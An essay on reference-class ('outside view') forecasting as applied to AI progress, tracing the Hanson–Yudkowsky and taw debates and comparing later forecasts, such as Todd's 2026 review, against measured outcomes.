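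The figures also don't show whether one project could pull far ahead, which was the main disagreement in 2008. The gap between 2 for Anthropic alone and 1.4 for all developers could be the start of a lead, but Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) relays two other possible explanations from METR. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. A large company speeding up over a year is unlike the scenario that Hanson attributed to Yudkowsky, in which a machine in a basement takes over the world after a weekend. It is closer to Yudkowsky's own 2013 version, which allowed for a project at Google and a build-up lasting months or years.

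Hanson's forecast was about the whole economy, where the expected effects are much smaller. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) believe that an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, but they consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline for advanced economies. At that rate an economy doubles in 14 to 18 years, whereas Hanson's next growth mode would double it in weeks.

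Hanson wrote that until there was substantial self-improvement by AI to observe, ideas from growth economics should shape how people think about AI, and mostly not the reverse. METR's estimate is early evidence of such self-improvement, so by Hanson's standard forecasters should now give the record of AI research some weight when choosing categories. Economists can do little with the estimate for now, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

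## Belief in a coming new world: the case behind "reference class tennis"

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about which past cases to use, but both expected machine intelligence to change the world. In January 2010 a pseudonymous writer called taw used the outside view to argue that it almost certainly would not. Taw posted the argument on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning that had split off from Hanson and Yudkowsky's shared blog. Taw put the singularity in the class of beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, and gave that class a success rate of 0%. Taw wrote that promises of eternal life had the same record, which counted against cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them later. Taw invited readers to look for a convincing class in which such things were likely, but doubted they would find one.

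Some readers put cryonics in the same class as heart transplants and CPR, which had saved people whom doctors would once have given up for dead. Others put AI with flying machines and space travel, which skeptics had said would never happen, or pointed out that farming and industry had brought new worlds. Yudkowsky assigned taw's skepticism to "beliefs the future will be just like the past", gave that class a success rate of zero too, and added "PONG".

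The Industrial Revolution is a weaker answer to taw than it looks, because taw was counting how often beliefs in a coming new world came true, and nobody predicted the Industrial Revolution. The record of past predictions shows how far to trust the people who make them. That record could be terrible even if the world changed often, so a class of events, like Hanson's growth eras, is a better guide to how often it changes.

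The bigger weakness is that taw gave no number of cases. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a chance from a short record, gives an event that has failed to happen in *n* similar cases a probability of

1 / (*n* + 2)

the next time. Fifty failed prophecies would leave a chance of about 2%, and 500 would leave 0.2%. One reader, who gave cryonics about 5%, observed that taw would have to show that far fewer than 5% of similar forecasts had come true.

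The rule also assumes that the cases are alike in whatever decides the outcome. Another reader explained that reference classes work because things that share visible features usually share hidden ones too. If predictions of a new world fail because people believe what they hope or fear, AI forecasts may well have the same fault. If they fail because the prophets had no mechanism in mind, AI forecasts are different. To find out which is true, one has to examine the reasons for the belief, which taw wanted to avoid.

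### An older game

The phrase "reference class tennis" and taw's awareness of the problem both predate this exchange. Six weeks earlier, in *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting*, taw (2009) had noted that climate science could be classed as mainstream science, which is usually right, as politicized science, which is less reliable, or as scientific prophecy of doom, which taw considered almost always wrong. Taw argued that anyone who thought hard enough could find a class to support any conclusion. Yudkowsky commented that many disputes "end in a game of reference class tennis" and recommended looking inside the thing itself. Taw then asked Yudkowsky for evidence that his weak inside view did much better than chance, and Hanson suggested compiling past questions, what each method had predicted, and who had been right.

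taw did see one way out, which was to agree on the class in advance, as planners of public works can. Nobody had agreed on one for AI.

Hanson and Yudkowsky had an early version of this dispute in October 2005, in the mailing-list thread where Yudkowsky asked for data close to repeated draws from one source. Hanson opened the thread by asking whether people overestimate technical change because they imagine how an innovation will come about and don't check how long similar ones took. Yudkowsky answered that nothing in the past was similar enough to AI. Hanson then proposed a reference class of predictions about events that the predictor had called unlike anything before, to see what fraction came true and how long they took.

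Yudkowsky asked why he shouldn't use predictions about technology instead, or predictions by people whose names end in N. No ready-made list existed, so whoever compiled one would tend to remember successes or failures according to what they wanted to prove. Hanson replied that inside views fail so often that a rough outside view usually does much better. He noted that simple linear models often beat expert intuition, although the world isn't linear.

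Hanson's 2005 class is close to taw's, but Hanson proposed counting the cases, while taw merely asserted the result. Yudkowsky's worry about selective memory is a good reason not to compile a list of cases from memory, but a researcher could still compile one by setting the search rules first and having someone else judge the outcomes.

### Coal, flight and the bomb

The best defense of taw came from a reader who listed resource scares. People feared running out of coal in the 1890s, food in the 1960s and later oil, and the details supported these fears, because the existing coal seams really were running low. A forecaster who ignored those details and looked at other 20-year periods since 1800 would have correctly predicted that the economy would keep growing at 2–3% a year. The reader also cited recessions, which always look like the end of capitalism, and election victories that seem to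 give one party power for good.

Yudkowsky accepted these as good examples, though possibly cherry-picked. He answered with nuclear weapons, powered flight, the Moon landing, computers and the internet. The physicist Leo Szilard had thought in detail about nuclear weapons, and Ted Nelson and Eric Drexler about something like the internet. Yudkowsky thought they had done better than people who said such a thing would never happen because it never had. But his list is cherry-picked too, because it leaves out the inventors whose detailed visions came to nothing.

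Another response was that none of these inventions had changed the long-run trends. Flight, for example, had not raised economic growth. On this account, the outside view allows for unprecedented events but rules out large effects from them. Someone else objected that the bomb had ended total war, which is a large effect.

The examples favor different methods because they concern different quantities. Growth over 20 years is a number with many past values, and most inventions are too small to shift it. Whether a particular machine will work depends on that machine. Even for growth, starting in 1800 matters because it leaves out most of the change from farming to industry, and a reference class that excludes the last big jump provides little evidence about the chance of another.

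### Any outcome fits some class

Yudkowsky answered taw at length in February 2010, in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*. His term "conversation-halter" means an argument used to stop a discussion and penalize anyone who continues it. He agreed that stopping is sometimes reasonable and illustrated this with invented homework records. In well over a hundred cases, students plan to finish eight to ten days early but finish only a day or two before the deadline. In 121 more, picturing the details makes students more optimistic. A new student with the same history now promises to finish eight days early and starts to explain why this time will be different. The forecaster can predict one day early and offer a bet, because the records cover both when students finish and how reliable such explanations are.

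Yudkowsky then set out the case for AI in the same way. Hanson's growth figures are at least some evidence about what might happen. But the only evidence that further argument would make the forecast worse comes, again, from experiments on students planning their homework. Yudkowsky was right about this gap, since those experiments never tested whether arguments about a new technology mislead people.

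Yudkowsky also showed how easily people can find a reference class after the fact. If one AI improves itself and races ahead of everyone, they can say it was like the origin of life. If the whole economy speeds up, they can compare it to the invention of agriculture, and if nothing happens, to the apocalypse predicted in the Book of Daniel. He wrote that if he had to play reference class tennis, he would group self-improving AI with the origin of life and the arrival of human design, and conclude that people who expect business as usual end up looking "pathetically overconservative".

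Finding a reference class that fits an event after it has happened proves nothing, but neither does a causal explanation, which is also easy to supply in hindsight. Before the event, the three classes lead to quite different predictions, so a forecaster can give each a probability and be scored on it.

Hanson protested in the comments that he had spent more time than most on Yudkowsky's arguments, and that it was unfair to present him as wanting to stop gathering them because of one projection. Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson usually didn't try to end discussions, but maintained that the June 2008 post had done so, and taw "even more blatantly". When Hanson explained that he had warned against relying too much on the inside view, not against exploring it, Yudkowsky replied that forbidding people to rely on an argument, on pain of losing prestige, was hardly better than forbidding them to explore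 it. Another commenter thought that Hanson had only predicted that a certain kind of evidence would be poor, and that anyone is entitled to do that.

Hanson and Yudkowsky then argued about aliens. For Hanson, the obvious outside view of a future contact was the record of earlier contacts. Yudkowsky asked why it wasn't the trend of contacts growing more peaceful as technology improved, which would imply that advanced aliens would be very peaceful. He thought Hanson used much the same reasoning to argue that AIs would trade with people. He wrote that in such cases people search for a reference class that supports what they already believe, and that calling the result the "outside view" hides the search.

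### Several classes, or none

One remedy is to stop looking for a single right class. Muehlhauser (2013), in *Model Combination and Adjustment*, proposed using several, weighting each by its relevance, and then adjusting the result for what is known about the case. In its simplest form, if the classes give probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, and the weights *w* add up to 1, then

*p* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …

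If a forecaster gives half the weight to taw's class, at 0%, and half to a class in which 60% of predictions came true, the estimate is 30%. With 90% of the weight on taw's class, it falls to 6%. The dispute then shifts from classes to weights, which is some progress because people can at least see how much they disagree. Muehlhauser's everyday example is choosing a restaurant from online reviews, a friend's opinion and one's own taste. A diner can learn from earlier meals how much weight to give each, but nobody has a similar record for reference classes for AI. Muehlhauser also suggested saying "an outside view", because "the outside view" hides the fact that someone chose it.

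In 2008, Yudkowsky had been unable to think of a case in which causal reasoning had beaten a trend. Muehlhauser later offered one. The speed of a single processor had risen for decades, through several changes in chip technology, so an outside view favored further increases. Engineers' reasoning about energy use and heat suggested that the increases would stop around 2005, and they stopped in 2004.

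A reader suspected hindsight, so a researcher working with Muehlhauser checked the industry's official roadmaps. The roadmaps listed the physical obstacles well in advance and dated them accurately. But the researcher found nobody who had predicted that speeds would stall, and the roadmaps of 2001 to 2005 still set targets that were far too high. The engineers understood the problem and apparently expected to solve it, as they had solved earlier ones. The case is therefore only a partial success for the inside view.

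Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, proposed in 2021 that people drop the terms "outside view" and "inside view" and instead name the method they were using. He had heard "outside view" used for extending a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for bias, and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. By his rough estimate, only a fifth of the uses involved a reference class. In the rest, people relied on the credibility of experiments that had tested something else.

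Yudkowsky predicted that people would start calling everything "reference class forecasting". To prevent this, he turned his 2010 condition into a rule that if a new case differs from the members of a class more than they differ from each other, the comparison is only an analogy. The rule is helpful with Christmas shopping, where the past cases are nearly identical, but it also lets new cases into a class more easily when the class is more varied. Beliefs in a new world range from biblical prophecy to political revolution, so AI might qualify for taw's class because the members of that class have so little in common. The rule should also require that the members of a class resemble each other.

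One commenter replied that shopping and AI differ only in degree, since a shopper also has to decide whether to count the last ten Christmases, every Christmas since growing up, or all of them. The commenter saw no reason to think that reference classes are more open to motivated reasoning than other methods. Another commenter noted that participants in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments often forecast well, even though they could always choose among many classes. This commenter thought that people reason badly about causes in complex social questions, and that a poor outside view often replaces an even worse inside view.

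The second commenter also gave an example from AI. Some people had argued that because computers had just reached both the computing power and the intelligence of an insect, human-level intelligence should arrive along with human-level computing power. But in 1990 the roboticist Hans Moravec had also thought that machines had recently reached insect level, and in 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom dated the same achievement to the 1970s. This reference class is tiny, but it suits the commenter's purpose, which was to question one step of an argument rather than to predict the future of the world.

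### Electricity or a new species

The best-known reference class for AI today comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) groups AI with electricity and the internet, and opposes treating it as something like a separate species. They don't mean that its effects will be small, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) they add that "normal" doesn't mean predictable either. The guide also explains why it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence within a year.

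In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July lecture to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He took that possibility seriously, but denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In October, The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026) presented him as arguing that earlier revolutionary technologies provide a road map for AI, against the idea that AI is a new species so different that historical analogies fail.

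Narayanan's condition is close to Yudkowsky's earlier argument about Moore's Law, that past cases are a guide until the process behind them changes. They differ on how abrupt the change would be, and a list of earlier technologies can't settle that. The species comparison is no better as a reference class, since humans are the only species of comparable intelligence whose arrival anyone can study. It is mainly useful for arguing that the technology class doesn't apply. In 2021 Kokotajlo had illustrated the word "analogy" with a sentence about this same choice between a technology and a new intelligent species.

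He now has better evidence. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their scenario with events and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July they had raised the figure to about 75%. A comparison like this can show which account is doing better even when people disagree about what AI resembles.

Something like taw's class is also still in use. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) trace the debate to 1990s science fiction and call this dream's continuing influence on it a scandal. That origin is a good reason to look for wishful thinking, but it doesn't affect Lifland and Kokotajlo's measurements.

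### Who underestimated AI, and why

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts, including his own, with AI progress over the previous 18 months. The general public and superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

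| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

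Todd's own two forecasts in the table were higher than most. The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

The results favor people who reasoned about the details. Todd considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts, with events moving 70–90% as fast as it predicted. Company leaders also did well, though they may have had the advantage of seeing unreleased models. Both predicted faster progress overall than occurred, which is the usual error of the inside view, but they missed by much less than Kahneman's textbook team. Business as usual was the right forecast for the economy, and most people correctly expected no large effect on output or employment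 by now.

It is harder to say how much of the error came from reference classes. Todd doesn't report how the superforecasters reached their numbers, so their poor result can't be blamed on the outside view. The result still makes Tetlock's tournaments less reassuring as evidence about AI. Todd explains only his own mistakes. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or fall back to the older trend, and he often chose a forecast halfway between the two. This resembles Muehlhauser's weighting, and here it did worse than following the recent trend would have. Deciding which stretch of the past to count is also the closest thing to a reference class problem in Todd's account.

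Todd's other mistake was to treat a rise in a score from 2% to 4% as equivalent to a rise from 10% to 12%. On the curve that AI progress was following, it was equivalent to a rise from 10% to 20%. He had corrected both errors by the end of 2025, and his forecasts became more accurate without his having to decide whether AI was more like electricity or a new species.
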